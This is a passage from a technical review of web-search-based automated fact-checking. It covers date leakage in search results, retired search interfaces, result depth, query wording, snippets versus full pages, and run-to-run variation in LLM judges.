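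The later information got in by several routes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches up to 2023. It passed a filter for November 2021.
- **Links to other articles.** An article from 2016 contained nothing new itself, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update, yet its text said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
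- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Such leaks can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. "NATO has 30 members" was true in November 2021, but a judge may reject the claim if the evidence packet contains the page about Finland, even though the search was supposed to stop in 2021. The problem is worse for older cutoffs because there has been more time for pages to be updated. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about 46% of the pages Google returned when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, and on 27% when it was in 2025.

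A search can also return a professional fact-check published after the claim was made, and the judge can then copy its verdict without weighing any evidence. The checker in *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes every page dated after the claim and every page whose date it can't determine. It also blocks professional fact-checking sites altogether. These filters should stop most copied verdicts, but they also discard undated pages that might have settled the claim, and a page updated after the claim can still get through if it keeps its old date.

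Reading the text can catch some of those pages. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that trains models to predict events. A language model checks the returned text of each result dated before the cutoff for anything that happened later. The 76% agreement in El Lahib and colleagues' audit suggests that such a filter would make a fair number of mistakes, although their model had the harder task of grading how serious each leak was.

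A more reliable approach is to search stored copies of pages instead of the live web. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses one such service so that every AI agent searches the web as it stood on 1 October 2026. The paper reports that the service returned none of 1,100 items created after the cutoff dates used in testing. In an audit of the returned text, 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries brought up material that was too new or that the auditors couldn't date.

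Another test compared the stored pages with an ordinary filter on publication dates. A model predicted the outcomes of 150 questions, since settled, from Polymarket, a betting market on future events. The test used the Brier score to compare the model's predictions with the market's odds at the cutoff. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The model did as well as the market with the stored pages but beat it by 0.052 with only the date filter, which suggests that later information had reached the model.

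El Lahib and colleagues report a much larger effect. On 93 questions, their model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked important information. But the second score comes from giving the model only leaking pages, whereas a normal search would mix them with many clean ones. The gap of 0.052 is probably a better guide to the effect of leaks that get past a date filter in practice.

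Searching stored pages doesn't restore the old ranking, however. Cole and colleagues report that the service slightly favored papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. A paper that few people knew in 2021 might now be the first result, so a checker that searches 2021 pages today could support a claim that it would have called inconclusive in 2021. The newer verdict may well be more accurate, but it doesn't reproduce a check run in 2021.

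### Search services that closed or changed

Repeating a published check also requires access to the same search service, and several ways of getting search results were shut down or changed in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's *Bing Search API retirement* gives 11 August 2025 as the date for retiring the interfaces that gave programs Bing results and ending existing customers' access. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025) reported the notice on 14 May, so developers had about three months to prepare.

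Microsoft directs customers to a service that lets AI agents use current web data while a language model writes a response. A fact-checker that needs a plain list of links and snippets for its own judge can't switch to this service and expect the same evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson got their Bing results from the old interface, so the Bing half of their comparison with Google can no longer be repeated as they ran it.

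Google has been closing its own interface in stages. It ended a version limited to chosen websites on 8 January 2025. It then announced changes to the version that could search the whole web, in January 2026 according to Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API*. Under Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, existing customers have until 1 January 2027 to switch, and new search engines can search only websites the customer selects. The suggested replacement covers up to 50 domains, and anyone who needs the whole web must contact Google about another product.

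Google confirms in *Custom Search JSON API* that the interface takes no new customers, so it has in effect already closed to researchers without an existing account. In *Custom Search JSON API returns 403 PERMISSION_DENIED on new org*, a developer who posts as spine describes trying three access keys in two projects and getting the same refusal each time.

Google removed the setting for 100 results per page without any such notice. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* first reported that the setting worked about half the time, and later that it had stopped working completely, which broke most tools that track Google rankings. Brafton's *Desktop impressions drop after Google modifies results parameters* dates the change to mid-September 2025 and quotes Google's reply that the setting "is not something that we formally support". VeriScore reads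 at most ten results, so it didn't need the setting. A checker that reads more now has to request several pages of results, and the ranking may shift between requests.

Access to Google results through outside companies such as Serper and SerpAPI isn't guaranteed either. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado (2025), announced on 19 December 2025 a lawsuit accusing SerpAPI of getting around the measures that protect Google's search results. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) reported that a judge had dismissed the case but given Google 21 days to file an amended complaint.

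Even if a search interface remains available, the same query searches a different web at a later date. Suppose a researcher checked a set of claims through Google in July 2025 and repeated the check in October. Between the two runs, Google completed its spam update and dropped the 100-result setting. Website owners may also have edited their pages, and some of the facts may have changed. The researcher couldn't tell from the new verdicts alone which of these changes caused a verdict to flip, and couldn't find out later without search results saved in July.

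## Number of results and wording of queries

Two researchers who use the same search service on the same day can still give the judge different evidence if they word their queries differently or keep different numbers of results per query, such as three and ten.

### What extra results add

Let rᵢ be the chance that the i-th search result supports a true claim. If the results were independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the first k supports it would be:

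P(k) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_k)

Each bracket is the chance that one result fails to support the claim, so their product is the chance that all k fail.

Song and colleagues provide rough values for r. They counted a search result as useful if their annotators marked it as supporting or contradicting the claim. The first result was useful 35.6% of the time, and the rate was above 30% for each of the first five. It was between 27.0% and 29.2% for the sixth to ninth results and fell to 13.3% for the tenth. Few claims had any contradicting results, so "useful" mostly means "supporting".

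The first row of this table applies the formula to these rates, using 30% for the second to fifth results and 28% for the sixth to ninth:

| Assumption | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are independent | 36% | 68% | 96% |
| All useful results belong to 60% of the claims | 36% | 54% | 60% |

The figure of 96% is far too optimistic. For 40% of the claims, the annotators read the whole list and found at least one part of the claim that no result supported or contradicted. Useful results tend to appear in the same list. Many pages name the director of a well-known film, some of them copied from others, but there may be no page that covers an obscure claim. A query that returns pages about the wrong person can also make all ten results useless.

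The second row keeps the same average rate at each rank but assigns every useful result to the 60% of claims that had enough evidence. Reading ten results instead of three then adds 6 percentage points, down from 28. The real gain could be larger, because some of these claims have much better coverage than others. But it can't exceed 24 points if ten results cover 60% of claims and the first alone covers 36%.

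### What else comes in

The judge is also more likely to see a misleading page when it reads more results. If each result has a 3% chance of appearing to contradict a true claim, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 9% with three results and 26% with ten. Under VeriScore's rules, a claim is inconclusive if one result supports it and another contradicts it, so a tenth result can undo a correct verdict based on the first nine. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misleading page, which stated that the Amazon has more than 430 species of mammal when the correct number was 427.

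Pages about someone with the same name can cause the opposite mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might return a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the judge would then accept the claim because of evidence about the wrong man.

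Even randomly chosen text can affect a model's answer. Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, tested this on the related task of detecting whether a statement can be checked, which doesn't involve verifying it. Given only the text of tweets about COVID-19, GPT-4o had a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 80.5%. When they added three randomly chosen snippets, precision fell to 83.3% and recall rose to 83.9%, which means the model labelled more statements as checkable.

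They also varied k from 1 to 10, this time choosing snippets for relevance and for the credibility of the source. Recall rose with k while precision slipped. The F1 score, which combines the two, was best at k = 3 (85.7%), dipped at 5 and was almost as high at 10 (85.4%). These differences are small and the task is different, so the results don't show that k = 3 is best for a fact-checker.

### Testing depth on verdicts

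Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how depth affects verdicts, although they searched hospital records instead of the web. Their system checks summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients. It splits each patient's records into short facts, retrieves the facts closest to a statement in the summary and asks Llama 3.1 70B whether they support it. At least three clinicians had labelled each statement. The table shows how often the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus on whether a statement was supported:

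| Statements checked | 5 facts | 10 facts | 25 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by a language model | 73.6% | 83.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Atomic claims from the model's text | 71.8% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| Atomic claims from clinicians' text | 71.5% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Sentences written by clinicians | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 77.9% |

Retrieving more facts helped most with the model's summaries. The model wrote them from the same records that the system searched, so support usually existed and a deeper search could find it. The clinicians also drew on bedside conversations and on notes missing from the dataset, and a deeper search can't find evidence that the records lack. The changes for the clinicians' sentences were small and well within the margin of error.

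Most statements kept the same verdict as the system retrieved more facts. When a verdict did change, it usually moved toward the clinicians' label.

A better ranking can partly make up for a small k. The figures above come from a search that used a second model to reorder the results. On the model's sentences, a simpler search reached only 65.8% agreement when it returned 5 facts, but 91.3% when it returned 50, close to the 92.8% of the search with reordering.

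The improvement up to 50 facts may not carry over to web search. Each fact is a sentence or a short claim, and the system treats everything in a patient's records as true. The fiftieth web result is a whole page that may be wrong or about something else.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured what share of the relevant documents a search found when it returned different numbers of results. On a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, a simple word-matching search found 22% with five results, 49% with ten and 81% with twenty. The winning system from a 2025 fact-checking contest found 73% with five results and 75% with twenty. On a collection of 394,269 abstracts used to check climate claims from social media, word matching found 8% with five results and 21% with twenty. Retrieving more results therefore helps most when the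 search finds the right documents but ranks them too low.

Those figures measure retrieval, and retrieving more evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. On the same climate claims, Llama 3.1 70B was 19.4 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. With evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant, it was 15 points more accurate than with the retrieved evidence. Part of the drop may be due to the dataset, because some of the labels can be guessed from the wording of the claims. On real-world claims checked against web pages, retrieved evidence raised accuracy by 6.8 points.

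Retrieving more results also can't help much if the judge is the main source of error. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, a keyword search found 39.8% of the relevant passages when it returned five results and 47.4% when it returned ten. But on some of the benchmark's data, even perfect retrieval would improve accuracy by only a point or two.

### How the query's wording matters

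A program that uses the claim itself as the query, as VeriScore does, sends the same words every time. This avoids a call to a language model and one source of variation between runs. But Song and colleagues warn that long, complex claims can fail as queries because Google doesn't return relevant pages for them. A false claim also puts its mistake in the query. If it names the wrong director for a film, some of the results may be about that director instead of the film. A query asking who directed the film would avoid this problem.

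The words of a claim may also differ from those of the evidence. In Usmanova and colleagues' data, social-media claims about climate had an average word overlap of only 0.047 with the relevant scientific abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.122 for another set of climate claims checked against Wikipedia. A language model could rewrite an everyday claim in more scientific terms before the search, but it might change the meaning.

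Some claims need more than one query. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder and that Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim could easily miss it. A second query about Alder would find the passage, but a model could write that query only after the first search had turned up the city's name.

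Running several queries doesn't necessarily give a fact-checker several independent chances to find evidence. Xie and colleagues found that models tended to repeat their queries even when told to look for new information. Such repetition may partly explain why the five-query Google set-up described earlier found support for no more claims than the one-query Bing set-up, though the two also used different search services.

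### When the search returns nothing

A badly worded query can return no evidence, as often happened before Metropolitansky and Larson removed the quotation marks from SAFE's queries. A search for the exact phrase "directed by Taylor Hackford" misses a page with the sentence "Taylor Hackford directed the film", even though it gives the same information.

Metropolitansky and Larson counted a claim as not supported if none of its queries returned a result. VeriScore's merged label has the same effect, so a true claim can count against an answer even when the judge had no search results to assess. This could also happen after a failed connection or a rate limit if the program treats a failed request as an empty list.

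Empty search results most affect checkers that send one query per claim. If 10% of queries returned nothing, such a checker would reject 10% of claims without any evidence. With five independent queries, all five would return nothing for only one claim in 100,000. In practice the risk is higher because one model writes all five queries, and if it puts quotation marks in the first, it may well put them in the rest. Storing the number of results with each verdict would let researchers separate claims rejected for lack of results from those the judge rejected after reading evidence.

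### When to stop searching

In FIRE, Xie and colleagues let the model determine how many searches to run, rather than fixing the number in advance. The model starts with no evidence. At each step it either gives a verdict or, if its confidence is low, writes another query. Once it reaches a set limit, it must give a verdict based on the evidence it has.

Xie and colleagues tried several stopping rules with GPT-4o-mini on 631 claims. The table gives the total search cost and the F1 scores for identifying true and false claims:

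| Rule | Search cost | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | $0.44 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| At least one search | $0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| At least two searches | $0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Model decides, but stops when searches repeat | $0.29 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Forcing the model to search nearly doubled the cost without improving the verdicts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra results may have added noise, but the differences in F1 are small, and chance could explain some of them. The last rule ended the search after two nearly identical queries or sets of results in a row. It cut the search cost by a third and left accuracy about the same.

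On 559 claims from three other datasets, FIRE's searches cost $0.20, compared with $2.93 for SAFE and $3.67 for another checker, FacTool. The average cost for SAFE and FacTool was 16.5 times FIRE's. Accuracy was similar overall, though on one dataset FIRE was worse than SAFE at identifying false claims (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.67).

FIRE saves so much because the model often judges a claim without searching, as GPT-4o-mini did for most claims in one of the datasets. A change of search backend can't affect those verdicts, but they are limited by the quality and age of the model's training data. The tests left out claims labelled "not supported" in two of the datasets, including the one used to compare stopping rules. FIRE would probably need more searches, and make more mistakes, on claims with little evidence either way.

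Other results also suggest that further searches soon stop helping. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of question answering in which accuracy stopped improving after about three searches. Usmanova and colleagues found that a checker modeled on FIRE did better than a single search on real-world claims but was far less accurate than a judge given the correct evidence.

### When new results push out old ones

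Another search can even remove evidence the checker had already found. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested collects up to 40 candidate passages per search but keeps at most eight in its evidence packet. After each new search, it compares all the candidates with the original claim again and refills the packet.

Suppose two searches have found all three passages about Acme's founder, and the one about Alder is in eighth and last place. A third search finds a passage about another company's founder, who was born in Paris. This passage resembles the claim more closely than the one about Alder's location does, so it takes eighth place. The judge can no longer connect Alder with France, and a true claim that had enough support after two searches is now inconclusive.

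This was rare when the system had few passages to choose from. In a test with collections of at most 52 passages, the search found the complete evidence for all 228 claims that had evidence, and the packet left out part of it for only two. A search of the whole web brings in many more competing passages, so the loss could be more common there. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one search procedure that reduces the risk by keeping linked passages together. A larger packet would also leave more room, but the judge would have more text to read.

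## Snippets, full pages and text limits

Two checkers that retrieve the same pages in the same order may still give their judges different text. One may provide only the search engine's snippets, while the other opens the pages and selects passages. Both leave out most of each page, and the verdict can depend on which sentences remain.

### How search engines make snippets

According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google builds snippets automatically, mainly from the part of the page that best relates to the search. Rewording a query can therefore change the snippets, and so the evidence packet, even if it returns the same links. Google sometimes takes the snippet from the page's meta description instead, a summary the site owner writes for search engines, and shortens it as needed.

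Site owners can also limit the number of characters in a page's snippet or keep sections of the page out of it, according to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*. Lowering the limit changes what a snippet-based checker reads, even if the article stays the same.

Search snippets are short, about 20 words long according to *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Rajendhran and colleagues print an evidence packet about Magna Carta in which many snippets stop in mid-sentence. One ends with "no free man could be imprisoned or outlawed except by", so the exception is missing. Another breaks off after "limitations on", but a third mentions taxation, which fills that gap.

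### What a cut can remove

The following page and claim are constructed. The page reads:

"Elena Varga became chief executive of Norvik Energy in 2019. In May 2023 the company announced that she had resigned and would leave at the end of the year. She withdrew her resignation that October and held the post until 2025."

The claim is "Elena Varga was chief executive of Norvik Energy in 2024". Three cuts of the page lead to three verdicts:

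| Text that reaches the judge | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | Contradicted | Varga appears to have left before 2024 |
| Third sentence only | Inconclusive | Nothing identifies "she" or "the post" |
| All three sentences | Supported | Varga stayed until 2025 |

A cut can also remove a date or a negation. If the extract stopped after "Norvik Energy", the judge would learn that Varga became chief executive but not when. If the page said "The company denied that Varga had left" and the extract began at "Varga", the judge would read the opposite of what the company said.

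The page title can sometimes supply context that the snippet lacks. VeriScore gives its judge the title of each result, so the third sentence might be enough under the title "Elena Varga, chief executive of Norvik Energy".

Checkers that open pages have the same problem, because they usually split the text into chunks, which a program ranks and retrieves separately. *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* gives the example of a chunk that begins "He then announced his resignation".

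According to the 2026 paper, a simple rule would accept this chunk as complete because it is grammatical and long enough, but a judge couldn't tell from it who resigned.

*LitSeg* (2026) shows such a cut causing an error. A chunk from Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* began with "His own death" and left out the earlier text identifying the man as the Judge. The model took "his" to mean another character, Clifford, and reached the wrong conclusion.

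*Adaptive Chunking* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of damage. It pairs each pronoun with the name it refers to and counts how many pairs the chunk boundaries split. For N pairs, let mᵢ be 1 if a boundary separates the name from the pronoun in pair i, and 0 otherwise. The score, called references completeness, is:

RC = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

If a document has 40 pairs and the boundaries split 6 of them, RC is 0.85. But a perfect score doesn't rule out other losses. In an example from *A New HOPE* (2025), one passage says that Joe is a professional driver and may therefore exceed the speed limit, and the next says that such exceptions apply only during the daytime. RC is 1 because "Joe" and "he" stay together, but a judge given only the first passage would wrongly accept the claim that Joe may speed at night.

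### Text limits in current systems

InfoAgent, an AI agent that researches questions on the web, replaces the search engine's snippets with its own. Its search tool opens each page, splits it into short chunks and adds the original snippet as one more chunk, because it can't fetch the main text of nearly 15% of websites. A keyword search then ranks the chunks twice, once against the query and once against the original snippet. Two more models then narrow the selection based on meaning, and a language model writes a new snippet of at most 128 tokens.

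The agent can also open a page, but the tool returns only the chunk that best matches the page's title, up to 2,048 tokens. On a long page about a company, that chunk may well be a general introduction, while the sentence that settles a claim about the company's 2024 accounts is further down.

Other systems set different limits:

| System | What the model reads from a search | What it reads from an opened page |
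|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Titles, links and Google's snippets, at most ten results | Nothing, since it opens no pages |
| InfoAgent | A rewritten snippet of at most 128 tokens per page | One chunk of up to 2,048 tokens |
| *Dr.Credit* (2026) | Up to three results per query, within 4,096 tokens per search call | Extracted evidence and a summary within 2,048 tokens |

InfoAgent and the agent in *Dr.Credit* answer research questions rather than check facts, but a fact-checker built on the same tools would have the same limits. Both use a language model to rewrite some of the evidence, and the model can drop a qualifier even when the text fits within the length limit.

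Limits can also interact. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested allows eight passages, but its total text limit has room for only six full-length passages and two thirds of another.

### Verdicts from snippets and from pages

In *Give Me More Details*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare snippets with full documents for 100 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The snippets contained enough information to reach the published rating for 46% of the claims, and the documents did for 82%. When annotators had to work out the ratings themselves, they got 40% right with snippets and 71% with documents. The ratings used seven labels, including "mostly true" and "partly true", so these figures would probably be higher for a checker with only two.

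One of the claims, from Arabic social media, was about mRNA vaccines. It looked true from the snippet, which left out information about deaths after vaccination. The full document reported no deaths in the vaccine trials, and the claim was false.

Annotators also found irrelevant text in 78% of documents, compared with 37% of snippets. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a model to pick out the useful sentences before judging the claim. Its F1 score was 40.9 with snippets and 46.0 with documents. Removing the limit on how many sentences it could select lowered the document score to 45.0. Simply adding the six sentences around each snippet gave only 41.7, perhaps because the decisive sentence was often elsewhere on the page.

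Malon (2024), in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, found a larger benefit from nearby text. His system writes questions about a claim, searches Google for each and has GPT-4o choose the most useful of ten results. It then opens that page and extracts five sentences that overlap with the snippet. On 200 claims, these were the results after changing one part of the system at a time:

| Evidence given to the model | Correct verdicts | F1, true claims | F1, false claims |
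|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentences from the best page | 75.0% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Snippet from the best page | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Snippets from all ten results | 73.5% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Five sentences, without title, site or date | 70.0% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Using the snippet alone produced 9 fewer correct verdicts out of 200, so at least 4.5% of the verdicts changed. Accuracy fell mainly on true claims, as we would expect if a short extract often lacks the support that a longer one contains. Removing the title, site name and date lowered accuracy about as much as removing the surrounding sentences.

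These differences are small, so chance could explain some of them. The system also bases later questions on earlier answers, so a shorter extract can change the searches that follow. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of shortening a single evidence packet.

### Three search engines, snippets and articles

In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared snippets with full articles across three search engines. They tested two correction systems, CoVe and RARR, on 819 news summaries from a dataset with deliberately inserted errors. Both write questions about a summary, look for answers and then rewrite the summary. Only RARR's instructions include worked examples.

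The searches used Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. In the snippet setting, GPT-4o-mini received the top five snippets. The study reports the full-article setting only for RARR. In that setting, a program split the articles into passages and selected the five closest in meaning to the query. The study reports scores for the corrected summaries but no verdicts on claims.

A language model rated the overall quality of each corrected summary. A second model estimated the probability that the corrected summary implied the human-written reference, which the table calls the match with the reference. These are RARR's average scores out of 100:

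| Search engine | Overall, articles | Overall, snippets | Match, articles | Match, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 64 | 67 | 24 | 40 |
| Bing | 63 | 69 | 28 | 49 |
| DuckDuckGo | 64 | 60 | 27 | 32 |

The three engines' overall scores differed by 9 points when the program used snippets, but by only 1 point when it used full articles. This suggests that much of the difference came from the snippets, and Vladika and colleagues note that Bing's were longer and more informative. They conclude that the engines mostly found the same articles, from which the program selected the same passages.

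The scores alone can't confirm that explanation, since different articles can lead to equally good corrections. Google and Bing results overlapped very little in the everyday searches described earlier, although news searches may be more alike. The selected passages may also have been too noisy for the choice of engine to matter. RARR scored 65 without search, slightly more than with full articles from any engine, and 75 when it received the original news article. Good evidence could therefore help, but the full-article setting often failed to supply it.

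The best engine also depended on the rest of the system. Bing leads in the table, but with CoVe, Google's snippets scored 56, Bing's 49 and DuckDuckGo's 47. Google also came first when Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini in RARR, scoring 66 to Bing's 64 and DuckDuckGo's 54. DuckDuckGo's snippets came last in all three comparisons.

### When the model decides whether to open a page

Some systems let the model decide whether a snippet is enough. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and accepted the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

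Walters and colleagues tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed after the models' training. Each model received the same stored list of ten Brave results for a given fact and could open the pages. An answer was stale if it gave the old value, and a citation was unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer:

| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
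|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) | 1.7% (17 of 990) | 1.3% (8 of 632) |
| Unfaithful citations | 6.4% (62 of 962) | 1.6% (11 of 683) | 2.3% (29 of 1,258) |

The models chose how much to read, so these figures don't show that opening a page prevents errors. The share of searches without an opened page ranged from 2.6% for one model to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was also the smallest model and had the most unfaithful citations, so the comparison is partly between stronger and weaker models. The facts may also have differed in difficulty.

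Walters and colleagues ran a separate test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They gave three models 50 claims that named an athlete's former club as the current one. When Gemma-4-31B had to search, it accepted 14 of the 50 and opened no page in any of those cases. It accepted none when the athlete's Wikipedia page was already in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, acceptances fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, and for Qwen3-8B from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Supplying the page also meant the models didn't have to choose among ten results, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the longer text.

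How much relevant information snippets contain depends on the subject. For sports, the stored snippets included the current club for 34 of 47 facts and the old club for 33, so they included both for at least 20. For changes to US drug labels, they included the new information for only 5 of 62 facts. A snippet-based checker would probably find conflicting evidence for many of the sports claims and too little evidence for most of the drug claims.

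### Searching by sentence instead of by claim

VeriFastScore, the faster checker by Rajendhran and colleagues, also reads only snippets, but it searches for each sentence of an answer instead of each claim. It combines the results into one set of about 186 snippets and gives them to a single model, which extracts and judges all the claims. Rajendhran and colleagues call this "sentence-level evidence", where "sentence-level" refers to the query, not the length of the extracts.

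Only 17% of the links from claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches, although about 60% of claims had at least one link in common. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave it the same label as VeriScore in 71.6% of cases when it used evidence from claim searches, and in 66% when it used evidence from sentence searches. The correlation between the two checkers' scores also fell, from 0.87 to 0.80.

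Changed verdicts account for less than half of that loss. The share of claims with a different label rose from 15.5% to 17.6%, while the share that VeriFastScore missed altogether rose from 12.3% to 15%. An earlier version, trained only on evidence from claim searches, dropped from 63.0% to 50.8%, almost entirely because it missed more claims. The test set for sentence searches also left out an older group of prompts that the other set included, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the evidence.

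Combining the snippets can also lead to wrong labels. One of the researchers reviewed 401 claims by hand and found that 8.5% had the wrong label. About three quarters of those were wrongly labeled as supported, often when the snippets covered unrelated contexts, or similar people and things from other times and places.

### Relevance, context and cost

The main advantages of snippets are relevance and price. In the English dataset of Hu and colleagues, a snippet averaged 37 words and a document 544. At those lengths, the judge would read about 8,500 words of snippets or 125,000 words of full text for an answer with 23 claims and ten results per claim. Snippets are also available for pages that a checker can't open. Hu and colleagues' program retrieved text from only 71% of the pages it tried.

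Full pages are most useful when the answer depends on context, such as a later reversal, a condition in a drug label or the date someone left a job. But the checker still needs a good way to select passages, as RARR's poor results with full articles show. Malon's five-sentence extracts are a reasonable compromise. A checker could also save money by opening pages only when the snippets are inconclusive.

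But this compromise makes the evidence depend on whether the page opens. When Malon's system can't fetch a page, it uses the snippet alone. If a website starts blocking the system between two runs, the model gets five sentences in the first run and only the snippet in the second, even though neither the page nor its search ranking has changed.

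## Same evidence, different verdict: separating retrieval from the judge

A checker can accept a claim in one run and reject it in the next even when the search returns the same evidence. The language model that judges the evidence can give different answers to identical text, and some checkers apply rules that change the model's label afterwards.

Pavlíček and colleagues found this problem when they tested whether extra searching improves verdicts. One of their search procedures, the gate, asks a model whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if it isn't. Another, the ledger, has the model plan up to three questions before it searches. Across the two procedures, 22 verdicts switched between right and wrong compared with a single search of a small collection. In 21 of these cases, the judge had received exactly the same request as after the single search, so the extra searching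 can't have caused the change.

### Repeating an identical request

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the single search twice on the same 293 claims. They did this with small stores of passages that annotators had marked as evidence, and again with full collections such as the whole of Wikipedia:

| | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Identical requests to the judge | 293 | 292 |
| Changed verdicts | 20 (6.8%) | 32 (10.9%) |
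| Right, then wrong | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong, then right | 4 | 11 |
| Correct verdicts, first run | 215 | 151 |
| Correct verdicts, second run | 212 | 152 |

The judge, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, ran with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. Its output can still vary between runs because a server processes several requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how it rounds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

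In these runs, the server was also reloading the model about a hundred times an hour. Pavlíček and colleagues later kept one copy loaded throughout a run on the full collections. In that run, the gate and the single search sent the judge identical requests for 248 claims, and only one verdict changed between right and wrong, compared with 5 of 245 before. This suggests the server caused the changes, but they didn't isolate the cause. Two back-to-back runs on the full collections had agreed on every claim, but both differed from an earlier run on 32 claims, so repeating a run immediately can make a judge look more stable than it is.

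Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested whether a model's output changes when the server is handling other requests at the same time. The task resembles fact-checking, in that a model reads documents about a medical device and labels them as satisfying a requirement, failing it or leaving the matter open. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each to a Gemma 4 model, with eight programs sending requests at once. When the server used software that makes each result independent of other requests, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run that sent one request at a time. Without that software, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. Using the software made the run 18% longer.

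Customers of commercial models usually can't choose such a mode. Suzuki repeated the 70 prompts on seven commercial models, each through two services. The probability that two runs on the same day gave different labels ranged from 0 to 13.7%. It was about 8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 5% and 8% for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these models don't allow temperature zero, so some of the variation comes from random sampling. The service can also matter, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own interface but on only 2 through Amazon's.

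Setting the judge's temperature to zero, where that is possible, makes its verdicts more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero, asking them to choose the better of two answers. Their flip rates ranged from 0.13% to almost 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate on one benchmark averaged 4.9% across all items, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. In fact-checking, claims with partial or ambiguous support would probably account for most of the changes.

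A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three models on 84 false claims that misrepresent scientific studies, and supplied text from the studies. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, but called fewer than half of them incorrect.

In other systems, most of the variation comes from retrieval. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit posts and writes a summary. For questions from large communities, 89.6% of answer pairs were nearly identical when the sources were the same. When the sources differed, only 1 of 8,657 pairs was nearly identical. Different posts can still support the same verdict, so a fact-checker's verdicts would change less often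 than these summaries do. But the result shows why researchers have to measure the effects of both retrieval and the judge in each system.

### From complete evidence to a wrong label

Pavlíček and colleagues saved the evidence packet, the judge's own verdict and the final label for every claim. This let them measure four steps separately: retrieval, search control (deciding whether to search again and for what), judgement, and validation by fixed rules. They took 100 claims from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0, two benchmarks based on Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims.

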